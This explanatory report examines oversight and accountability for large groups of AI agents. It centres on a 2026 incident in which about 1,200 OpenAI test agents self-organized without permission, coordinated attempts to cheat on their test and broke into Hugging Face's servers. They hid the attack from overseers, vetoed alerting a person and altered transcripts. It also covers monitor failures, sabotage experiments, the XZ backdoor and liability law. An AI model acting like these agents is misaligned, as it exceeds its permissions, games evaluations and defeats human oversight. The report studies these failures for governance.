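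Companies delete logs because keeping everything is expensive and can expose private information, since the logs may contain users' messages and documents. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have nothing stored. The shop's invoices went wrong a few weeks after the library's release, so the logs might have disappeared before anyone knew to look for them. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, extending it if an investigation begins, and keeping them longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases.

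When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, reporting rules did not specify what these records should contain. The European Union's AI Act required companies to report serious incidents involving the AI systems it classed as posing systemic risks. Under a draft code of practice, companies were to describe the chain of events and analyze the root cause, but the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to use. Public databases of AI incidents were little help because they relied on news stories and voluntary reports that rarely included an agent's logs.

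## Whether people can watch and stop a large group of agents

People can trace a failure only after it has happened. To prevent harm, a person has to refuse the work before the agents do it, notice trouble while they work, or stop them and undo what they have done. Each of these gets harder as the group grows, but in different ways depending on whether the group has a coordinator.

### Approving work beforehand

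Many tools for running agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. If n agents each trigger r requests an hour and a person needs m minutes to judge each one properly, the person needs nrm minutes an hour. At four requests per agent per hour and three minutes per request, five agents fill the whole hour. With 50 agents at the same rate, the person has only 18 seconds for each request.

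Many people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by users had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to help, for example by showing a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

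Reviewers can tire when agents ask for too many approvals, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a mathematical model that treats a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request uses up. In the model, asking for more approvals helps at first, but beyond some point it makes oversight worse. Turan has not yet tested the model on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers could tire reviewers on purpose. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often, so some of them may be replacing approval with monitoring.

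A coordinator can submit one plan for the whole job, so the number of approvals need not grow with the number of workers, but each approval then covers more work. For the date library, the engineer could have approved a plan of four sensible jobs, none of which mentioned Universal Time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers tend to assume an agent will do what its plan says. Coordinators like Cursor's also keep changing their plans, so a person who approves only the first version soon has little idea what the workers are doing.

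A group without a coordinator may have no plan for a person to approve. The person can instead answer each agent's requests, which multiply as the group grows, or set the rules and tests in advance, as Carlini did for the compiler. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who work with agents already do some of their oversight in advance, when they configure the agents and plan the work. Rules and tests apply to a thousand agents as easily as to five, but they catch only the problems that somebody foresaw.

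### Watching agents as they work

The best recent figures on how many agents one person can supervise come from software developers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight typically ran three. The most each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

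The researchers then built a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed attention. They gave 16 people 20 minutes to complete six programming tasks with it and 20 minutes to complete a similar set without it. At their busiest, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at once with the dashboard and 2.31 without it. They finished an average of 5.69 tasks with it and 4.19 without it. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

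These numbers probably overstate how many agents a person can hold to account, because participants didn't have to review the code or merge it. But most of them were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and might manage more with practice. The participants also divided up the work themselves, so the study doesn't show how many agents a person could supervise through a coordinator agent.

Reading speed also limits how much people can oversee. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, it would take four to ten people to keep up with one agent writing continuously. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents do more than people can review.

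Even people who have time to look can miss a problem. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more than 100 developers worked with an agent that sabotaged their code, and 94% failed to notice. Even when a monitor explicitly warned of the problem, 56% accepted the malicious code. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who rely on automation for a long time lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. They recommend that companies rotate the people who watch agents, train them to recognize fatigue and make sure they keep practicing the work themselves.

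If a group of agents has a coordinator, a person can follow the coordinator's history instead of every agent's, but that history consists largely of the workers' summaries. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when planners, workers and checkers pass results among themselves, important information can be lost before any person sees it. Adding workers makes this worse because the coordinator has to condense more.

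Without a coordinator, a person can read the agents' messages directly if the messages pass through a place the person knows about. The volume makes this difficult, since 50 agents send 2,450 messages in a round if every agent writes to every other. A shared board is easier to follow because each agent posts a message only once, but it still fills up faster as the group grows.

### Stopping the agents and undoing their work

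A person can tell a coordinator to stop assigning work, which is simpler than telling every agent. However, the coordinator might misread or ignore the instruction, and workers that are already running may carry on. A dependable stop has to come from software outside the agents that can shut them down or cut off their accounts and network access. This works just as well on a group without a coordinator. In either case, the person needs a complete list of the running agents, which gets harder to maintain as the group grows.

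It may also be unclear who has the power to stop the group. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups that one organization governs from those whose agents belong to several. In the first kind, the organization can shut everything down. In the second, each organization can withdraw only its own agents, and on the open internet there may be no central authority.

Stopping agents doesn't repair what they have already done. A code history makes it easy to reverse one change, but other agents may have built on that change before anyone notices the mistake. In the date library, the engineer would have to undo the leap-year repair as well as the time-zone repair. At Cursor's peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, someone who noticed a mistake an hour late might have about 1,000 later changes to check. Some actions can't be reversed at all. The company could withdraw the faulty library, but the shop's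 customers would already have their invoices.

### An organization that nobody planned

In July 2026 a large group of agents organized itself at OpenAI without permission. The company had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well two of its models could attack software. Many of their tasks turned out to be impossible or nearly so. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

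METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of nearly ten a minute.

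The agents soon had leaders. About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder shared its notes with the newcomer, which became a leading coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other coordinators became more active.

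The agents also adopted conventions to avoid interfering with one another. They used HOLD and STOP to tell others to wait or stop, VETO to block a proposal, and "owner" for the agent in charge of something shared. When one owner stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and took over the job. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

The agents therefore communicated as equals, although work was assigned partly through a hierarchy. Acceptance depended on owners and vetoes, but nothing forced an agent to respect them, and some agents ignored holds. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. A person reading the agents' board could hardly have intervened in that time. Apache's developers also treat silence as consent, but they allow time for people in other time zones to object.

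Most of the agents' joint projects were attempts to cheat on the test. Some agents thought Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have information about how OpenAI scored it. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from limited access on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, so a person who checked on them once a day could have missed the whole escalation.

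The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. The agents' conventions helped them manage one another but gave people no warning. When one agent proposed emailing a real person, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering" and the first complied.

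### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI had several earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a test and saw them using a message board, but the staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

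On July 4 the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI investigated, took the service offline and replaced it, which also erased the message board. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents set up a new board the next day. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the earlier board was in use, and removing the board did not change the model. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) describes the agents as persistent.

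OpenAI says some staff had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about it or understand its significance. Staff had monitored some of the agents' activity, but the company had no reliable way to turn what they saw into a decision to stop, and a coordinator among the agents would not have provided one.

OpenAI did not discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. Investigators found the connection on July 20, when credentials they had recovered matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

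OpenAI then needed more than one command to stop the agents. On July 20 it stopped the tests, shut off 311 places where agents had been leaving messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but found and shut down another version on July 29. Material that agents leave can also outlast them. On July 19, agents running a different model had used some of it to regain access to one of OpenAI's systems.

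Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests.

### What the investigation took

METR's investigation shows how hard it is for people to review a large group's work even after the agents have stopped. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

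Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At a typical reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second, a person would need more than 50 hours to read one million. Even if every transcript were only one million tokens long, reading all of them would take one person about 34 years of full-time work.

The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The model use cost roughly $400,000. These agents often directed large trees of subagents, so METR was also supervising a hierarchy. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

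METR's agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were investigating. One described an attempt to slip a malicious change into Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. A second agent, asked to check this account, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that its agents were lying, but it isn't confident that it would have caught them if they were.

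Using a different model, as Anderson recommends for monitors, might have reduced this bias. METR still considers the agents essential, because people could not have done a similar investigation in six days without them.

### Whether the group depended on its leaders

METR used an agent to identify the 11 most important coordinators of the attack, and all of them had stopped running by early on July 12. Activity then fell sharply, which seems at first to show that a group like this stops when it loses its coordinators.

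But many other agents stopped at the same time as the coordinators, about 1:30 that morning. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents shut them down. The remaining agents also had less reason to continue, because they had not learned from the attack how to cheat on the test. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, which makes it even harder to tell what effect losing the coordinators had.

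There are some signs that the group could replace its leaders. The founder had already handed over to a successor, and a different agent became an important coordinator on July 13. Later agents found the board and picked up some of its conventions. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the group was a tribe with shared norms and institutions, not a swarm whose members simply react to their neighbors. If so, removing the leaders might not stop the group, because newcomers could learn its norms from the board.

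The incident is also poor evidence about systems that people deliberately design to be self-organizing. OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, so it had no plan for overseeing them as a group. It had also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. A company that sets up a shared board for its agents could read the board from the start, limit what the agents can access, and decide in advance when to stop them.

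### Small groups or automated monitors

Davenport (2026) concludes in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, argues that agents need a person in the loop. Davenport thinks this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because no person or group of people could keep track of what more agents were doing.

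Davenport doesn't cite a study for the number, but it is close to the most agents that the developers studied by Long and colleagues had run at once, and well above the three that most of them found typical. However, a person may not need to watch every agent if something else checks the results. In an Anthropic project that Davenport's limit would prohibit, a thousand agents could write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without anyone reading each step, because a computer checked it.

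A limit on the size of groups might also have missed the case that prompted it. OpenAI thought it was running tens of thousands of agents that each worked alone, not a group of 1,200. The limit would have helped only if it also covered agents that had some way of finding one another.

The main reply to Davenport is that automated monitors can grow with the group. Davenport mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind expect agents to monitor one another, though they admit that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. In *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, a theoretical study, Ray (2025) finds it efficient to match the best supervisory agents with the best worker agents, but a theory can't show how often real monitors miss something.

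OpenAI has chosen to increase monitoring rather than limit agents to smaller groups. It argues that communication between agents isn't a problem in itself, and its models can still work in groups through channels it provides. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, and wants to cover every use in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

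OpenAI is also building tools to halt every agent of a given type or on a given task, and a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered a page. It plans to set out which behavior staff must escalate, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and who has the right to stop it.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI reached this conclusion already knowing what to look for. The June alert also shows that a warning helps only if the person who receives it acts. The new rule addresses this by making a pause the expected response to doubt, so staff don't have to show that one is necessary.

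Monitors could still overwhelm people with false alarms. Suppose 1,200 agents each take 60 actions an hour and a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand. The monitor would raise 72 false alarms an hour. If each took ten minutes to check, 12 people would have to check them continuously. A company could group related alarms or have another model sort them, but then people would depend on that model to choose what to show them.

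Those who favor coordinators can argue from the incident that agents form hierarchies anyway, so a company should appoint a coordinator whose assignments it can read. Those who favor self-organization can reply that the coordinators in the incident appeared without permission and handed the role to one another, so appointing one would not have stopped others from appearing. They would put the controls in the environment, as Bariach and Law propose, by limiting which channels, accounts and computers agents can reach.

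The second argument fits this case better, because OpenAI's failures were in its controls on the environment and its staff's response to warnings. But when such controls fail, people need to see quickly who is directing the agents. Forlini quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who calls analyzing agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" and isn't sure why leading AI companies don't do it.

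## Who answers for what a group produces

OpenAI had to answer for its 1,200 agents in July because it had started all of them. Responsibility is harder to assign when many people contribute to one product and none of them employs the others. Open-source projects have dealt with this for decades. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the most detailed methods for assigning responsibility.

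### How a change gets into the Linux kernel

Suppose a developer discovers that a disk driver loses data when a computer wakes from sleep. Without being assigned the job, the developer writes a patch, describes the problem and ends the description with a "Signed-off-by" line giving a name and email address. According to the Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux kernel's development, maintainers can't merge code into the main version of the kernel without this line.

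By signing off, the developer agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which Linux adopted in 2004 after a company called SCO claimed that the kernel contained its code. The developer certifies one of three things:

- They wrote at least part of the patch and have the right to submit it under the kernel's open-source license.
- They based it on earlier work whose license allows them to submit it.
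- They received it from someone who had made the same certification, and haven't changed it.

They also agree that the project can keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely. The certificate covers the right to submit the code, not whether the code works.

The developer then has to find out who can accept the patch. A file called MAINTAINERS lists the people responsible for each part of the kernel, the files they cover and the mailing list they use. It also gives each part a status, such as "Supported", which means that someone is paid to look after it, or "Orphan", which means that nobody does. An outsider can therefore see which parts nobody is responsible for before anything goes wrong.

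Anyone on the mailing list can comment. Satisfied reviewers can add their names to the patch, although they don't guarantee that it is free of mistakes. The Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* explains that most maintainers keep their own copy of the code for the part of the kernel they look after. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds a second sign-off and puts the patch in that copy. The patch may then go to the maintainer of a larger part of the kernel.

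Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merges the maintainers' copies into the main version during a merge window of about two weeks after each release. Developers then test the result for several weeks before the next release. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reported that the window for Linux 7.4 brought in a record 19,671 commits. That is about one a minute, day and night, so Torvalds has to rely on the maintainers' judgment. Developers choose their own work and discuss it openly, but patches are accepted through a hierarchy, and the sign-offs record who handled each patch at each level.

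### Tracing and repairing a fault

Suppose the disk patch makes some laptops crash after the next release. A developer can find the faulty change by testing a version from halfway through the list of changes, then repeating this with whichever half contains the fault. This takes about log₂ n tests for n changes, so 15 are enough for the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3. But if two changes cause a crash only in combination, this method identifies the later one, even if the earlier one contained the mistake.

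When a change to the Linux kernel causes a fault, the sign-offs on that change show developers whom to contact. Under the kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, whoever writes the repair adds a "Fixes" line naming the faulty change, and may also have to mark the repair for older versions. An investigator can follow these links years later. Developers should get most such repairs merged within two weeks, and some within two or three days. If the original author has disappeared, the maintainers still have to find someone to make the repair or undo the change.

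The people who signed off are responsible for fixing the fault, but they usually aren't legally liable for the damage. Under the kernel's license, version 2 of the GNU General Public License, the software comes without a warranty and the user bears the risk, as far as the law allows. Most other open-source licenses have similar terms. Without these terms, a volunteer who gave away a program could face a ruinous lawsuit over one mistake.

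Someone who lost data in the crash can therefore see who accepted the patch and ask for an explanation and a repair, but probably can't make any of those people pay. Cranefield and Oren would call this soft accountability. Businesses that want more can buy a support contract, such as the one Red Hat sells with its version of Linux. Similarly, the shop with the wrong invoices would have a much better claim if it had bought the date library under a contract instead of downloading it for free.

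### The XZ Utils backdoor

A 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux, showed how these arrangements can fail.

In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ. The following spring, little-known accounts complained on the mailing list that XZ was developing too slowly and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project, and reminded them that it was an unpaid hobby. Jia Tan kept doing good work, and over the next year gained the right to change the code and publish releases. Many researchers suspect that the accounts that pressed Collin were part of the attack.

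In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like ordinary test data. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the project's public code history, so anyone who checked only the history would have missed the script. On some systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins.

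Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had no role in XZ. While testing a development version of Debian, he noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on March 29, about five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Distributors went back to older versions of XZ. Collin removed the malicious code and published a clean release in May.

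The records showed which account had made each change, but nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the account. Collin, who had been deceived like everyone else, did much of the repair work.

The kernel's sign-offs might not have prevented this, because Jia Tan could have signed a false certificate. Since 2023 the kernel's rules have required a "known identity" instead of a real name, and Jia Tan had been a known identity in the XZ project for two years. Several levels of maintainers would probably have helped more. At XZ, Jia Tan could write, accept and release a change, whereas most kernel patches need someone else to accept them. But maintainers can be deceived too. Shortly before Freund's discovery, Collin had proposed kernel patches that would have listed Jia Tan among the people responsible for its XZ code.

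An attacker could use agents to build up many such reputations at once with little effort. A good record under a stable name is therefore weak evidence that anyone will answer for the work. A project that needs someone to answer for it has to know who is behind the account, but that requirement would exclude some honest contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Who signs for code written by agents

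Linux developers agreed in late 2025 that a human must be accountable for every patch, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The resulting rules, set out in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, let an agent find a bug, then write and test a repair. The agent must not sign off on the patch, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), and it must never send anything to the maintainers itself. The human submitter has to review all the AI-written code, check that it complies with the license, sign off and take full responsibility.

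The submitter also has to understand the patch and be able to defend it. If they can't, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets maintainers reject it without a detailed review. These duties go beyond the certificate, which concerns only the right to submit.

They also limit how much a group of agents can contribute. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At that rate, reading the million lines that Cursor's agents wrote in a week would take about 400 to 800 hours. Nobody could honestly submit that much code to the kernel without months of reading, but maintainers cannot easily tell whether someone signed without reading.

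The kernel's developers have had more trouble deciding whether contributors must disclose their use of AI. At first, a patch was supposed to carry an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and model. In July 2026, *coding-assistants* (Brauner, 2026) proposed replacing the names with "LLM" (large language model) because naming products gave software companies free advertising. Others wanted to drop the tag altogether. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected on the Linux kernel mailing list that the tag was already useful for many of the patches he handled.

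By October Kroah-Hartman supported removing the tag for AI-assisted changes, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). About 10% of the changes in Linux 7.3 had the tag, but developers believed far more had involved AI. Some contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it. By early November the documentation no longer asked for the tag.

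Maintainers still want contributors to say how they made their patches, but in the email that introduces each patch instead of in the code's permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. The change does make code harder to trace, but so many contributors left out the tag that its absence never showed that a person had written the code. The change doesn't affect answerability, because a human still has to sign off.

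Other projects have set different rules. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, also uses the DCO, but in 2025 its developers decided to decline code they believed AI had generated. They thought the unsettled copyright status of AI output made it hard for anyone to certify the DCO honestly. In early 2026 the compiler project LLVM, which doesn't use sign-offs, adopted a rule that a person must read AI-written work before asking others to review it.

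| Project | AI-written code | What an agent may do | What the human submitter is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Allowed | Write and test a patch, but not sign off or send it | The DCO, a full review and the whole contribution |
| QEMU (2025 policy) | Declined | Help with research or debugging, if none of its output goes into the patch | The DCO, with no AI-generated code in the patch |
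| LLVM (2026 policy) | Allowed | Help with a contribution, but not act in the project's public spaces without a person's approval | Having read the work and being able to answer questions about it |

None of the three lets an agent be held accountable in place of a person. Their rules also don't depend on whether the agents had a coordinator. If five agents wrote the patch together, the maintainer still deals with one human submitter.

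### Too many hands

A named submitter can answer for a patch, but harm may result from many people's decisions. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about the moral responsibility of public officials.

Thompson would judge each person in an organization by what they did or failed to do, and by whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Thompson rejected two common alternatives, which are to blame whoever is in charge or to blame the organization as a whole. The person in charge may have had no way to know what subordinates were doing, and blaming the whole organization treats an official who fought a bad policy like one who promoted it.

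This approach works fairly well for the date library. It would examine the engineer who wrote incomplete tests, whoever decided that agents could ignore objections, and the manager who set the release date. Thompson later put more emphasis on the people who design and oversee an organization. In the run without a coordinator, those people would include the person who set up the board.

But sometimes a group causes harm even though nobody acted unreasonably. The philosopher Christian List thinks we can hold the group itself responsible in some of these cases. List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organized groups are agents in their own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List gives three conditions for being an agent. It must represent its surroundings in some way, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue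 them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public square doesn't, even though it may behave in ways that none of its members intended.

Voting is one reason to think a group's judgments can differ from its members'. Suppose three agents should merge a repair only if it is correct and matches the documentation.

| | Is it correct? | Does it match? | Merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
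| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on whether to merge the repair, they refuse it. If they vote on each of the two conditions and apply the rule, they merge it, although two of the three would have refused. An investigator couldn't explain the merge from the agents' individual opinions alone, because it also depended on the voting procedure. But a person may have chosen that procedure, and the investigator could ask them why.

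In an October 2026 discussion with Franklin about groups of AI agents, List described "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. He asked whether we should treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame. The law often fills this gap for companies by making the company pay even if no employee is individually liable. List thinks this is a useful template for AI, but doesn't assume all of it will apply. For example, a court can take a company's assets, but it isn't clear how it could punish a group of agents.

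### Whether blaming the group excuses its owners

Critics worry that owners will use the group as an excuse. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that people confuse two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own principles. Calling a system autonomous to explain a failure, such as an agent deleting a company's database, can distract from the people who trained it, put it to work and gave it the permissions that made the failure possible.

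Air Canada tried a similar excuse in 2024, when it told a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for wrong refund advice its website's chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

An owner might avoid liability more easily through a separate legal entity. Franklin said in the interview that Argentina's government was considering legal recognition for corporations run by AI. A company could move its riskiest work into such a corporation, leave it with little money and let it go bankrupt when someone sued. Courts can sometimes hold the owners of an ordinary company liable when they use it this way, but an injured person can't count on that.

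List's proposal need not have this result, because a court can hold both a company and its managers liable. In a 2021 paper, he suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or if someone has accepted liability for them. The second option, at least, gives an injured person someone to claim from. Making a group of agents liable would help the shop only if the group had money or insurance, which would have to come from people or companies.

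Group agency also doesn't fit every group. OpenAI's agents had shared projects and a common message board, so they arguably met List's conditions for a time. Anthropic's competing sellers only watched a public list and matched one another's prices. They were more like List's crowd, and if nobody can hold a crowd responsible, group agency doesn't close the responsibility gap in their case.

Blaming a person can be unfair too. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they could hardly control. Medsker and Virmani warn that companies may rely on hidden workers to keep "autonomous" systems reliable while exposing those workers to liability. A kernel developer can decline to sign off on a patch they haven't had time to read, but an employee whose manager expects a thousand approvals a day may be unable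 to refuse. In that case, it makes more sense for the employer to answer for the result.

### What a coordinator agent can answer for

A coordinator seems a natural choice to answer for a group. It may meet all three of List's conditions, and it can explain what it asked for and why it accepted a result. These explanations give people some of the benefits of soft accountability. But a coordinator often sees only summaries, so its explanation may be incomplete. The explanation also may not reflect how the coordinator reached its decision.

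A coordinator, like a Linux maintainer, can accept or reject work. A careless maintainer can lose the trust of colleagues and eventually the position, but a company can replace a coordinator with a new copy, and the old one has no money to pay compensation. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, punishing agents didn't change their behavior. A coordinator also doesn't choose how much checking its owner will pay for.

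So a coordinator is better understood as a place to look for the cause. If the date library's coordinator accepted the faulty repair, an investigator can use the record of that decision to find the coordinator's instructions, then the person who wrote them. In a group without a coordinator, the investigator can use the rules of the shared board to find the person who set them. This may take longer if several people edited the rules, but the company that runs the agents can still name one person to answer questions about the rules, so it doesn't need a coordinator agent to have a responsible human.

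### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act assigns duties according to a system's use and each party's role. It classes certain systems as high-risk, including many used for hiring, judging creditworthiness and grading students. The provider is the person or organization that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The deployer is the one that uses it. Their main accountability duties for high-risk systems are as follows.

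| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build a system that records events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do this |
| Dealing with problems | Correct the system if it doesn't comply | Monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents |

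None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* says the changes that took effect on December 2, 2026 concern new banned uses and the labeling of AI-generated content. Makers of general-purpose models already have duties, but these concern the models rather than how a customer organizes its agents.

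The date library probably wouldn't be high-risk even in 2028, so the shop would have to rely on other laws. The EU has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Its new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can presume some of this if the technology makes it too hard to prove. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or property damage, so the shop couldn't claim for its lost money. The rules also exclude free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

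### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is guidance for organizations, not a law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January, and IMDA published a revised one in May. Under the framework, organizations should define who is responsible for what, both internally and with suppliers, and audit whether human oversight still works. They should also enforce approvals through the software where possible, because an agent may forget or get around an instruction in its prompt.

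IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a company that scored requests to its IT help desk by how much harm a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Agents handle the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a person regularly audits their work. For the next 30%, an agent proposes a solution and an engineer has to approve it. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, without agents.

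The AI Act doesn't distinguish hierarchical systems from self-organizing ones. IMDA does describe systems with a supervisor, "swarms" whose agents hand work to one another, and sequences of agents, but it says no architecture is right for every task. It suggests that a swarm may suit open-ended work, but it also tells organizations to treat complexity as a risk factor, for instance when agents make decisions collectively. A self-organizing group might therefore need stricter controls, but its owner would be no less responsible for it.

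This is sensible, since a company shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by removing its coordinator. But it doesn't settle how a company should meet its duties in a group with no obvious center. The AI Act's oversight rules depend on a person being able to understand a system and stop it, which may be hard if the agents belong to several companies. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't specify when several interacting agents count as a single system.

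### When the agents have different owners

Suppose the shop's agent asks an accounting firm's agent to prepare its invoices. The accounting firm's agent uses the faulty date library and puts the previous day's date on them. A customer's agent counts the 30 days allowed for payment from the day the invoice arrives, and pays on the last day. The shop's agent counts from the date on the invoice, so it treats the payment as a day late and adds a late fee.

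The customer can start with the shop, because the two have a contract. The shop can't avoid its obligations by blaming its agent. Air Canada tried this and lost. In most American states, the law expressly allows software agents to make contracts for their owners, even if no person reviewed the terms. The shop can turn to the accounting firm, although their contract may limit how much the firm has to pay. The firm can turn to the company that makes the library if the firm paid for the library under suitable terms. If the firm downloaded it for free, the firm probably has to bear the loss under the license.

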